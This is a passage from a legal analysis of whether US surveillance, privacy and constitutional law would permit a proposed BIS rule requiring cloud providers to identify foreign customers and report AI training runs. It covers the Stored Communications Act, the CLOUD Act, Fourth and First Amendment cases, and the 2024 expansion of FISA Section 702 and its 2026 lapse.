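The Stored Communications Act restricts disclosure but, as CDT accepts, does not stop the government from ordering a company to collect, verify and keep information it would not otherwise want. BIS could therefore drop the training-run reports and keep most of its identification program. Any investigator with a suitable subpoena could then obtain each new file. The legal standard for obtaining the start-up's records would not change, but the records would contain more information.

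The act already offers a narrower way to keep evidence. Under section 2703(f), an investigator who is seeking legal process can tell a provider to preserve a particular account's existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once. This works only if the provider still has the records when the investigator asks, a gap the two-year rule was meant to fill.

The critics focused on training-run reports, but the yearly certification might also violate the Stored Communications Act. Its totals would not be a problem, since they describe the provider's business. But details that let BIS work out who held an unverified account would be records about a customer, at least where the provider had given the customer access before finishing the identity check, as BSA wanted.

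The ban on sharing records also protects customers only against American federal, state and local agencies. BSA notes that a provider may give records other than content to "any person other than a governmental entity", and lawyers generally read this to include private companies and foreign governments. If Nvidia does demand customer lists from smaller cloud companies, the Stored Communications Act doesn't stop them from complying. It doesn't stop an American provider from giving the opposition editor's name and login times to the police in her country either. The provider's contract, its principles or another country's law might stop it, and the act would still protect the contents of her files.

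### Suzlon and the foreign customer

The 2024 draft required reports only on foreigners, so the critics' argument depends on whether the act protects foreigners. Salgado and Litt assume it does. The leading decision on the question is *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Suzlon, an Indian maker of wind turbines, was pursuing a civil fraud case in Australia. It asked an American court to make Microsoft hand over emails from the Hotmail account of Rajagopalan Sridhar, an Indian citizen then in prison abroad. Microsoft objected that the Stored Communications Act forbade it to disclose them. Suzlon replied that Congress had meant to protect only Americans. The court sided with Microsoft because the statute protects "any person" who uses the service, and nothing in it limits those words to citizens.

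Although Suzlon was a private company seeking content and BIS is an agency that sought records, the reasoning carries over easily because section 2702(a)(3) refers to a "subscriber" or "customer" without mentioning nationality. The decision binds courts in California and Washington, where Google, Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters. It matters especially to foreigners abroad because they generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

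Sridhar's emails were stored on servers in the United States, and the court declined to say whether the act would apply to data stored abroad. Congress partly answered that question seven years later.

### The Dublin server

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug-trafficking investigation. The messages were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the messages, arguing that an American warrant has no force in Ireland. It lost before two judges but won in 2016 in the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York.

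The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018 but never decided it. Daskal explains in *Microsoft Ireland, the CLOUD Act, and International Lawmaking 2.0* that the CLOUD Act, which Donald Trump signed on March 23, made the dispute moot. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* says that the CLOUD Act "simply clarified existing U.S. law". This overstates the case, since the only appeals court to rule on the question had concluded the opposite. The department's claim that investigators must meet the same standards as before is better supported. They still need a warrant to read the Lisbon start-up's files, but it no longer matters whether the American provider keeps them in Virginia or Frankfurt.

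The change matters less for identity records, since Microsoft had handed those over in 2013 without objecting. It does prevent a provider from putting its customer files out of reach by moving them to Europe. According to Microsoft, the duty can also apply to any provider with "minimum contacts" in the United States, so customers may not be able to avoid it by using a European cloud company with an American branch. But the CLOUD Act doesn't solve the problem with BIS's proposal, because it enforces demands made under the Stored Communications Act, and the training-run reports would be made without such a demand.

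### A challenge that few customers can use

An American warrant may require a provider to disclose data that another country's law forbids it to disclose. The CLOUD Act lets the provider ask a judge to cancel or modify the demand on grounds of comity, the respect that courts show for other countries' laws. The law firm ZwillGen's summary, *CLOUD Act Bilateral Data Access Agreement*, calls this a new statutory right. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that complying would create a material risk of breaking the foreign law. The judge then weighs, among other things, how much investigators need the data and how strongly the foreign government objects.

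The Lisbon start-up meets the first condition, but the statutory right covers only the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. Neither Portugal nor the European Union has one. The right is also limited to content, so even with an agreement it wouldn't help with a subpoena for names and login records. The provider could still argue comity under older, judge-made law, which the CLOUD Act left in place. It would have to use that argument to raise any conflict with European data-protection law, including the GDPR's Article 48 on foreign demands.

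### The executive agreements in use

The other half of the CLOUD Act deals with foreign police who want data from American companies. Before 2018, they usually had to send requests through the US government under mutual legal assistance treaties, and American courts reviewed each one. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* reports that both American and foreign officials found this too slow. The act lets the executive branch make agreements that allow selected governments to send orders directly to the companies.

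Such a government must meet standards on human rights and the rule of law, and its orders must concern serious crime. The orders may not target US persons or anyone in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice confirms in its answers to frequently asked questions that the foreign authorities need not show probable cause, the American standard for a warrant. Deedman and Propp (2025) point out in *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* that an agreement does not itself oblige a company to comply. It removes the American ban on disclosing content, and any obligation to comply comes from the requesting country's own law.

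Only two CLOUD Act agreements are in force, one with the United Kingdom since October 2022 and one with Australia since January 2024. The British and American numbers below come from the Justice Department's first report to Congress, as reported in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025). The Australian number is a corrected government figure reported in *Australia fast tracks access to US user data* (Information Age, 2025).

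| Who asked | Period | Orders or requests | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | October 2022 to October 2024 | 20,142 | 20,105 under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act, mostly interception; 37 for stored data to use as evidence |
| United States | October 2022 to October 2024 | 63 | All but one for stored data |
| Australia | To September 3, 2025 | 107 | Mainly stored communications, judging by applications in 2024–25 |

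Britain's total is so large because it uses the agreement mostly to gather intelligence. Salgado describes most of the orders as wiretaps. Deedman and Propp add that a British interception warrant also covers messages the provider has already stored. IPCO, the body that oversees British surveillance, reported in its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* that some American companies returned content going back several years, whereas ordinary interception collects up to six months of future messages. MI5, the domestic security service, argued that judges needed to assess only the choice of target. The commissioner disagreed and made every agency state the period its request would cover. The intelligence agencies recorded 14 breaches of the agreement that year, but the commissioner found no systemic failure.

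The agreements have made some investigations faster. Australian officials told Information Age that data had come back in as little as three days, compared with more than a year through the old channel. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979* (2026) reports that the orders contributed to seven arrests and two convictions in 2024–25. But Britain kept sending treaty requests at the same rate, so the Justice Department got none of the relief Congress had intended.

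It's unclear how much of this affects cloud customers. The British figures aren't broken down by type of service, and the Australian orders that have become public went to companies such as Meta, Discord and Snapchat. The agreements could still matter to the Lisbon start-up, because the ban on targeting Americans doesn't protect a Portuguese company. British investigators looking into a serious crime could order the start-up's American provider to hand over its stored files without going through a US court.

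American demands for business data stored abroad appear to be rare. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft gave US law enforcement content that three foreign enterprise customers had stored outside the United States, one of them in the EU or a neighboring free-trade country. It also received 115 US warrants for consumer content stored abroad. AWS reports that since 2020 it has made no disclosures under the CLOUD Act of content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Both companies have an interest in reassuring foreign buyers, and their figures cover only content.

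### Proposals for reform

In March 2026 the legal publication Lawfare published a series of proposed amendments to the 1986 law ahead of its 40th anniversary. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) argues that critics have misread the 2018 act as a new surveillance power and that governments have used its agreements too little. It proposes three changes.

The first would require investigators who want a business's data to ask the business before asking its cloud provider. This is already Justice Department policy, and Microsoft says it always tries to redirect such requests to the customer. Writing it into law would let the Lisbon start-up's own lawyers contest a demand about, say, a dishonest employee. The requirement would not apply if the start-up itself were the suspect, which is the situation BIS wanted identity files for.

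Daskal would also allow agreements with bodies such as the EU. It is unclear how a bloc of 27 countries would satisfy the current conditions, which were written for a single government. Talks with the EU and Canada have stalled. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a policy paper on transatlantic digital relations, says events that year froze the European negotiations. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* urged Canada's government to suspend its talks until it could guarantee stronger safeguards than Britain and Australia had obtained. An EU agreement would give European governments faster access to evidence. It would also let a provider defending the Lisbon start-up's files bring the statutory comity challenge for the first time.

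Daskal's third change would bar governments from using CLOUD Act agreements to support decryption orders. It responds to a British order that reportedly required Apple to make encrypted backups readable. Daskal says Britain used its agreement to support the order, although the Act provides that agreements may not create a duty to decrypt. The Justice Department says any such duty comes from British law alone. That is technically correct, but the agreement is what would let Apple lawfully send the decrypted data to London.

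In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose ending the exceptions that let investigators obtain some stored content without a warrant, requiring better notice to users, and letting defendants exclude evidence that the government obtained unlawfully. For cloud companies, the most relevant part may be a new definition of "processing services", which could settle whether renting out machines makes a company a remote computing service. Depending on how Congress worded it, the definition could strengthen or weaken the case against reporting.

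A customer cannot use any of these protections if a court has forbidden the provider to tell the customer about a demand. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) proposes that customers appoint a trusted third party in advance. With a judge's permission, the provider could notify this proxy, who could then contest the demand without telling the customer.

Congress has considered bills to modernize the 1986 law in every session for the past 15 years, according to Brookings, but the law's most outdated rules remain. In June 2026 two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the latest Email Privacy Act in the House and Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches* (2026) reports that the bill would require a warrant for old emails. Like Pell and Salgado's main proposal, it deals with content rather than subscriber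 records.

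## Airbnb v. New York City and the Fourth Amendment

Congress could permit training-run reports by adding a sentence to the Stored Communications Act, but a statute cannot override the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. The closest court decision is *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (2019), in which Judge Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked a city law that would have required home-sharing platforms to hand over customer records every month.

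New York State has banned most apartment rentals of less than 30 days since 2010, unless a permanent resident stays in the apartment. To catch illegal rentals, the New York City Council voted unanimously in July 2018 to make Airbnb, HomeAway and similar platforms report every short-term rental to a mayoral enforcement office, even if nobody suspected the host of anything. Each report would give the apartment's address, the host's name, home address, phone number and email, the number of nights rented, the platform's fees, and details of the account the platform paid the rent into.

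A platform that failed to report would owe up to $1,500 a month for each listing, or a year's fees from that listing if those were higher. The judge calculated that, under the city's first reading of "listing", Airbnb would have faced more than $1 billion in penalties for refusing to comply in 2016. The city switched to a milder reading later in the same hearing.

Airbnb and HomeAway asked for a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues. They had to show a better than even chance of winning, and Judge Engelmayer found that they had done so under the Fourth Amendment. His opinion is therefore one trial judge's careful prediction of the outcome, and no other court has to follow it.

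### The platforms' own papers

The city argued that the records were about hosts, so the platforms had no privacy interest of their own. Engelmayer answered by citing *Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision about hotel registers. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address and license plate, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer who asked. Police could arrest on the spot any owner who refused. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In the same case, the appeals court had explained that the register was the hotel's private property, even though guests supplied the information.

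Engelmayer viewed a platform's database in much the same way. The company wants to keep it from rivals, and customers are more likely to stay with a company that guards their details. Cloud providers have both of these reasons to keep customer records private.

The judge readily found that the demand for records was a search or seizure, even though it came from a legislature rather than the police and no officer would have entered Airbnb's offices. Courts have long applied the Fourth Amendment to orders to produce business records. The city also pointed out that the platforms' privacy policies warn users that the authorities may obtain their data. The judge replied that this warning might weaken a host's claim but did not affect the company's.

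### Why a monthly copy was too much

An agency that wants business records for a regulatory purpose usually doesn't need a warrant. But its demand must be relevant, specific and limited in scope, and the company must be able to contest it before facing a penalty.

Engelmayer gave the city credit for sending nobody onto the companies' premises and for listing the data precisely, which left officials little room to act arbitrarily. But he called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". The law would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016. He compared the law, which had no end date, to sending every platform the same subpoena every month.

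The city said the data would make illegal rentals easier to find. It had sent the two companies only 15 targeted subpoenas, and the judge did not think this short record showed that targeted requests couldn't work. He also worried that the same logic would let a city collect every medical provider's patient records to look for billing fraud, or every credit-card company's restaurant charges to look for tax evasion.

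The lack of review was a separate defect. The city suggested that the platforms could object through the lawsuit itself, but a challenge to the whole law would not let a platform contest a particular month's demand.

The platforms' other arguments were less successful. The law required them to obtain hosts' consent to the reports, and Engelmayer was not ready to find that this consent was too coerced to satisfy the Stored Communications Act. His position lends some support to the idea that a compulsory contract clause could authorize training-run reports.

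The case ended without a final ruling on the law. The city settled with Airbnb in 2020, and the council replaced the monthly reports with quarterly ones that left out many private rooms and apartments rented for four nights or fewer in a quarter. In 2023 the city began enforcing a different law, which requires hosts to register themselves and bars platforms from processing bookings for unregistered hosts. BSA's proposal that foreign AI developers notify the government themselves would work in much the same way.

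### The bank cases and the Corporate Transparency Act

The government's best authority is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations required banks to keep copies of customers' checks and to report domestic cash transactions above $10,000, with the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. The Supreme Court upheld both requirements. It accepted that banks would collect some of this information only because the government wanted it, but found that the reports were limited and related to a legitimate concern about crime. Two of the six justices in the majority, whose votes were necessary to form it, warned that significantly extending the reporting requirements would raise difficult constitutional questions.

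In December 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, relied on *Shultz* to uphold the Corporate Transparency Act. The Act requires many companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owns them. For cloud customers, BIS later chose the Act's test for who counts as an owner.

In *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025), Judge Brasher reasoned that the rule applies uniformly, so officials can't use it to single anyone out, and that it requires no more detail than the bank reports did. He also pointed to safeguards that let only certain agencies request the data and require auditors to check how the Treasury uses it. New York's law had few such limits, and the city admitted that the public could obtain some of the data through records requests.

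Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a reporting program violates the Fourth Amendment. The Center for Individual Rights, which represents opponents of the ownership law, says in *Texas Top Cop Shop, Et Al. v. Todd Blanche, Et Al.* that the law affects 32 million small organizations. That is far more than the number of Airbnb bookings in New York. But each organization has to report only a few facts about its owners and update them when they change, whereas New York wanted a continuing record of what each host did and earned.

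The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) thinks the decision could matter for anti-money-laundering rules generally, but applying it to cloud providers calls for some caution. The plaintiffs challenged the law as a whole, so they had to show that it had no valid applications or no plainly legitimate scope. The act also requires companies to report on themselves, while BIS wanted providers to report on their customers. *Shultz* is closer to the BIS proposal in that respect.

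In March 2025, however, a trial judge in Michigan held that the ownership law was an unreasonable search. A Texas judge had also blocked the law, but the Supreme Court lifted that order before the appeals court had ruled on the law itself, according to Thomson Reuters' *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*. The Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025, but a group of states still asked the justices in 2026 to settle the matter, warning that a new administration could bring back the full law.

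The Supreme Court declined to hear either the Texas or the Eleventh Circuit case on the first day of its 2026 term, according to *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* (2026), from the legal news service MLex. The refusal sets no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in its three states.

In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money-transfer and similar businesses in 30 zip codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Trial judges in Texas and California soon blocked the order for businesses that sued, mainly on administrative-law rather than Fourth Amendment grounds. Still, a $200 threshold is the kind of extension that two Supreme Court justices warned about in 1974.

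### What customers can claim for themselves

A customer who objects in her own name faces the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a company normally have no Fourth Amendment claim when the company passes it to the government. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *United States v. Miller* (1976), holding that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips. Three years later, the Court extended it to the phone numbers people dial.

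Miller lost even though the Bank Secrecy Act had required his bank to keep such records. Together, the two bank cases seriously weaken constitutional objections to customer files, because *Shultz* lets the government order a company to create a file and *Miller* stops the customer from objecting when officials ask for it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. The police had obtained records of which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, because they reveal far more than a bank file does and nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them. McCutcheon (2024), in *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, argued that the Court had effectively overturned the doctrine without saying so.

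The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) did not go that far. In 2019 a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant that required Google to find the phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

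On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, even though they obtained records of only two hours of Chatrie's movements and got them from Google. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. Google had begun storing location histories on users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change probably protects its users better than the ruling does.

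For cloud customers, *Chatrie* mainly strengthens the protection of files. Justice Kagan's majority opinion compares location histories with emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. The ruling probably does little to protect names and payment details, because the majority distinguished *Miller* rather than overruling it, and a company's name and card number look much more like a deposit slip than a location history.

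The login records that BIS wanted providers to keep are a harder case, because they would roughly trace an engineer's travels. An American engineer could point out that *Chatrie* protects even two hours of location data. The government would reply that an IP address often shows only a city, and that a cloud account, unlike a phone, does not go with its user into private places such as a doctor's office. Several federal appeals courts declined to protect IP addresses after *Carpenter*, and they may well do so again.

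Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through smartphone apps. Some state courts still apply the doctrine broadly. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites a recent Pennsylvania decision holding that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. It predates *Chatrie* and may not survive it. But if judges hesitate to protect Google searches, they are unlikely to protect records of an order for 2,000 chips.

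### Customers abroad

The Lisbon start-up probably can't make even these arguments. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American agents searched two houses in Mexico that belonged to a Mexican citizen awaiting trial in the United States on drug charges. The amendment protects "the people", which the Court took to mean members of the national community and others with substantial connections to the country. The Brazilian student in Ohio has a good claim to be one of them, but a foreign company that only rents chips from an American provider probably doesn't.

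The houses were in Mexico, whereas the start-up's records might be in Virginia, but that difference may not help the start-up much. In a 2016 case about foreign-intelligence collection, the Ninth Circuit held that the target's location mattered, not where the government obtained the data.

Foreign customers therefore depend on the provider to object. An American cloud company can challenge the seizure of its own business records, even when those records describe foreigners. This gives the start-up some protection, but only if the provider chooses to use that right. A company that values its government contracts might hand over everything the statutes allow, and the start-up would then have no constitutional complaint. Even a provider that did go to court would probably argue about the commercial value of its customer list rather than the danger to the opposition editor if her login times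 leaked.

### The First Amendment argument

Opponents of reporting can also invoke freedom of association. California required charities that raised money there to give the state's attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors. The Supreme Court struck down this rule 6–3 in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). It held that such a rule must have a substantial relation to an important public interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

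California failed the second requirement. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to file donor information. Investigators hardly ever used it, and they could have asked a particular charity for its list when they needed it. The state had also accidentally published nearly 2,000 of these confidential filings online.

Engelmayer had made a similar objection to New York's law, that the city would collect everything because that was easier than asking about particular suspects. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which had won against California, also filed a brief against the ownership law in the Eleventh Circuit. Brasher didn't rule on the First Amendment because the plaintiffs had mentioned it without arguing it.

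In a cloud case, the association argument would be strongest for American political or religious groups that rent servers. A government list of such customers could reveal who was organizing and discourage others from joining. The argument is much weaker for a company training a model, because renting chips is not a way of joining a cause.

Foreign customers have a further difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American readers of the opposition editor's website might have a better claim, because in 1965 the Court recognized a right to receive foreign publications. They would probably need evidence that the identity check had driven the editor offline.

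The government has a partial precedent for identity checks themselves. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require pornographic websites to verify users' ages, despite adults' complaints that they would lose their anonymity. The Court applied a fairly lenient test because states may keep such material from children. BIS could not rely on that reason, but it could cite the ruling to show that an identity check does not automatically violate the First Amendment.

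### Keeping, producing and reporting

No court has ruled on BIS's proposal, so how these precedents would apply to cloud screening is a matter of inference.

A duty to identify customers and keep the records is the least vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge. *Shultz* upheld a similar duty for banks, and the hotel owners in *Patel* did not challenge the requirement to keep a register. Such a duty can still be bad policy. If thieves copy the Lisbon founder's passport from the provider's files, she is harmed but has no Fourth Amendment remedy.

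The legality of demanding records from providers depends mostly on procedure. A subpoena for a suspected customer's file would satisfy *Patel* if the provider could challenge it before paying any penalty. A rule that let officials inspect any file immediately and fine a provider for refusing would probably be unconstitutional. The government might argue that cloud computing is a closely regulated industry, in which companies must expect inspections. Engelmayer found that courts had accepted this argument only for mining, firearms, liquor and junkyards.

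Routine reporting is the most vulnerable of the three to a Fourth Amendment challenge, because the government receives the information without suspecting anyone and without a judge reviewing the demand. But a reporting rule can still survive, as the bank and ownership cases show.

| Reporting rule | Who reports on whom | What triggers a report | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act rules | Banks, on customers | A cash transaction above $10,000 | Supreme Court upheld them in 1974 |
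| New York's 2018 law | Platforms, on hosts | Any short-term rental | Trial judge blocked it in 2019 |
| Corporate Transparency Act | Companies, on their owners | Being a covered company | Eleventh Circuit upheld it in 2025 |
| BIS's draft on training runs | Cloud providers, on foreign customers | Training a large model that could aid cyberattacks | No ruling |

BIS's training-run report is more like the bank rules than New York's law. If 50 foreign customers a year trained models large enough to require a report, officials would receive 50 reports rather than a copy of the provider's customer database. *Shultz* also gave the government more freedom to require reports on foreign transactions than on domestic ones. But if the technical conditions were as loose as CDT feared, many more customers would qualify, and the comparison with Airbnb would be much stronger.

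The report's contents are more vulnerable to legal challenge. A name, an address and an estimated number of operations are roughly what a bank reports about a large cash transaction, but details of training and cybersecurity practices go well beyond that. A final rule would be safer without those details, and safer still if a provider could ask a neutral official to review a demand before facing the $11.5 million penalty.

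A requirement to report every foreign customer would be much harder to defend, because it would give the government a regularly updated list of people and companies it had no reason to suspect. A provider would have a good chance of blocking it. To challenge the narrower training-run report, a provider's lawyers would probably lead with the Stored Communications Act, since that argument doesn't depend on what a judge considers reasonable.

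## The 2024 expansion of FISA Section 702 to data centers

Congress has already let the government obtain customers' data from American providers without a separate court order for each customer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress passed in 2008 and let lapse in June 2026, let intelligence agencies compel communications and cloud companies to help monitor foreigners abroad. In April 2024, while BIS was still taking comments on its draft, Congress extended that duty to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Officials said they needed the change for one kind of company, which they refused to name in public.

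### How Section 702 works

Under FISA's ordinary procedure, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that there is probable cause to believe a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 replaced this with yearly approval of a whole program. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves the rules, the agencies can choose targets themselves under those rules for up to a year.

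They then send directives to providers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes one that requires "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" and under which the government will supply the selectors "from time to time". A selector is typically an email address or phone number that a target uses. A provider that objects can ask the court to cancel or modify the directive.

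The agencies may target only non-US persons whom they reasonably believe to be abroad, and only to get foreign intelligence. That includes information about terrorism and spying, and information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American defense, security or foreign affairs. The Lisbon start-up could therefore become a target without anyone suspecting it of wrongdoing, for example because it was training a model for a foreign army.

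The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net. The figure leaves out the people who wrote to those targets. If an American client emails the start-up while it is a target, the agencies also collect her message, which they call incidental collection. The FBI can later search the collected messages for her name without a warrant. It reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but down from 119,383 in 2022.

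### The company that won in court

In 2022 a company asked the surveillance court to exempt some of its services from a directive, while accepting that the law covered the company when it provided certain other services. The court agreed to judge each service separately and ruled for the company, and the appeals court for surveillance cases upheld the decision in 2023. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order and Related 2023 Opinion* (2023) made both rulings public, with the company's name and the nature of the services blacked out.

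At the time, the law covered four main kinds of company: telecommunications carriers, electronic communication services, remote computing services, and any other "communication service provider" with access to messages in transit or in storage. The government argued that the company was either an electronic communication service or one of these other providers. The court said that an electronic communication service lets its users send or receive messages, as an email host does. The judge thought the disputed service was more like a mobile phone, which people use to send messages but which doesn't count because another company supplies the connection.

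The government did not argue that the company was a remote computing service, the category that probably covers IaaS. The ruling therefore left intelligence agencies free to serve directives on ordinary cloud companies. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports a widespread belief that the case concerned individual data centers for cloud computing. That would fit the government's choice of arguments, since a company that only houses other people's computers doesn't store or process anything for the public.

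### What the new wording added

In December 2023, the House Intelligence Committee first tried to reverse the rulings with a bill that never came to a vote. A revised version became part of the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024), which kept the four existing groups and added a fifth.

Congress changed "communication service provider" to "service provider" in the catch-all group. A company no longer needs access to communications to qualify. It needs only access to equipment, including equipment that "may be used" to transmit or store communications but does not yet carry any. Congress also added "custodian" to the list of people who can be made to help on a covered company's behalf, which already included its officers, employees and agents. It exempted businesses that serve primarily as hotels and similar lodging, dwellings, community facilities or food service establishments.

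No published ruling interprets the new text, so the table applies its wording to four ways the Lisbon start-up might get its computing.

| Supplier | Old definition | 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that rents storage and processing to anyone | Covered, as a remote computing service | Covered, as before |
| Data-center landlord that provides space, power and cooling for the start-up's own servers | Probably not covered | Probably covered, because its staff can reach the servers |
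| GPU rental firm that rents AI chips online to anyone | Probably covered, because it sells processing to the public | Covered |
| GPU rental firm that leases a whole cluster to one customer | Doubtful, because it may not serve the public | Probably covered, because the servers could store communications |

Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any data sent over a wire. A start-up's training files would qualify when it uploads them to a rented server, even if the server never handles an email.

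The expansion matters most for the data center's landlord. If the start-up rents computing from an American cloud company, the agencies can serve a directive on that company. If it installs its own servers in a data center in Virginia, the landlord may be the only American company they can serve. The government may have wanted to close this gap. The landlord doesn't have the keys to the start-up's encrypted files, so a copy of the start-up's disks might be of little use, but the landlord could let an agency tap the cables.

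### Barber shops and official promises

ZwillGen's *FISA 702 Reauthorization Amendments* (2024) warned that the new text would cover data centers and commercial landlords, and could cover cleaning contractors and delivery workers. The law firm's founder, Marc Zwillinger, had been an amicus, an outside lawyer who advises the court, in the surveillance litigation. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, added barber shops, laundromats and dentists' offices to the list. More than 20 organizations said in a letter, described in EPIC's *Wired* (2024), that the definition might let the National Security Agency (NSA) compel "almost any US business" to help.

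The law's wording doesn't rule out recruiting a barber shop, but an agency has little reason to do so. The Brennan Center has a better argument about data centers. An email company can find a target's messages and hand over only those, but a data center's landlord can't, so it would have to give the NSA access to the equipment and trust the agency to keep only the foreign targets' messages. This is a serious objection for cloud customers because one building can hold the data of thousands of companies, many of them American.

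The Justice Department replied in a letter that the attorney general endorsed and sent to Senate leaders. The department promised to use the new definition only for the type of company in the litigation (Garland, 2024). It said very few companies provided the same service, offered Congress a classified list of them, and promised a report every six months. It explained that Congress had kept the wording vague to avoid alerting foreign adversaries to how the agencies collect intelligence.

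The letter also emphasized that the agencies could not target anyone inside the United States. That was true, but the critics were asking which companies would have to help and whose messages the agencies would collect along with the targets'.

A letter from one attorney general doesn't bind the next. The Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar statement of intent in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), but it did so 12 days after the bill became law, and courts usually give little weight to explanations that come after the vote. The FBI's record is another reason for doubt. Goitein (2026) testified for the Brennan Center that from 2018 to 2024 Section 702 required the FBI to get a warrant before opening Americans' data in some criminal investigations, and that the FBI never complied.

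None of this proves that either administration broke the promise about data centers. Outsiders can't easily check, because the list of companies is classified.

### The repair that Congress dropped

The Senate passed the 2024 bill after Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's chairman, promised to try to narrow the definition in later legislation. His committee adopted a provision to do so, and the civil-liberties group Restore the Fourth published the text. The provision would have limited directives under the new wording to companies providing the type of service at issue in the 2022 and 2023 rulings. The government would have had to show each such directive to the surveillance court within seven days, and the court could have canceled it.

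Restore the Fourth objected that the public still wouldn't know which companies the law covered, because the proposed fix identified them only by referring to the redacted rulings. That is a fair complaint about secret law, but the fix would have been much better than a letter because it would have let a judge enforce the department's promise.

The House committee's version of the intelligence bill left out the fix, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. In December 2024 it was dropped from the annual defense bill during closed-door negotiations, according to The Intercept (2024). Supporters were still trying in 2026, when the Senate bill S. 3893 included sections to end the expanded definition and limit directives to these companies.

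### What the 2026 lapse did to the definition

The 2024 act extended Section 702 for only two years. After short extensions in the spring of 2026, the law expired on June 12. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* (2026) reports that Democrats had opposed renewal since Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies.

Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new certification in March and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that they will expire on March 17, 2027. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the judge who issued the March ruling had raised concerns about agencies' tools for filtering the raw data.

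The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the lapse repealed all of Title VII of FISA, including Section 702 and the expanded definition of a provider. However, Title VII still applies to any directive in force on June 12. A data center that had already received one must keep obeying it, is still protected from lawsuits, and can face contempt proceedings if it refuses.

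It is less clear whether the government could now use the definition to compel a data center to assist if it had no directive when the law lapsed. The transition rules preserve "authorizations" as well as directives, so the government could argue that an authorization still in effect lets it issue directives to new companies. A company could answer that the power to issue directives ended with Section 702. Only the surveillance court could settle the question, and it might do so in secret.

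A nearly identical definition also remains in Title VIII of FISA, which the repeal didn't touch. The U.S. Code's *§ 1885. Definitions* lists the same "service provider" with access to equipment. Title VIII protects companies from lawsuits over the help they give intelligence agencies but doesn't empower the agencies to demand that help, so the remaining text isn't the 2024 expansion itself.

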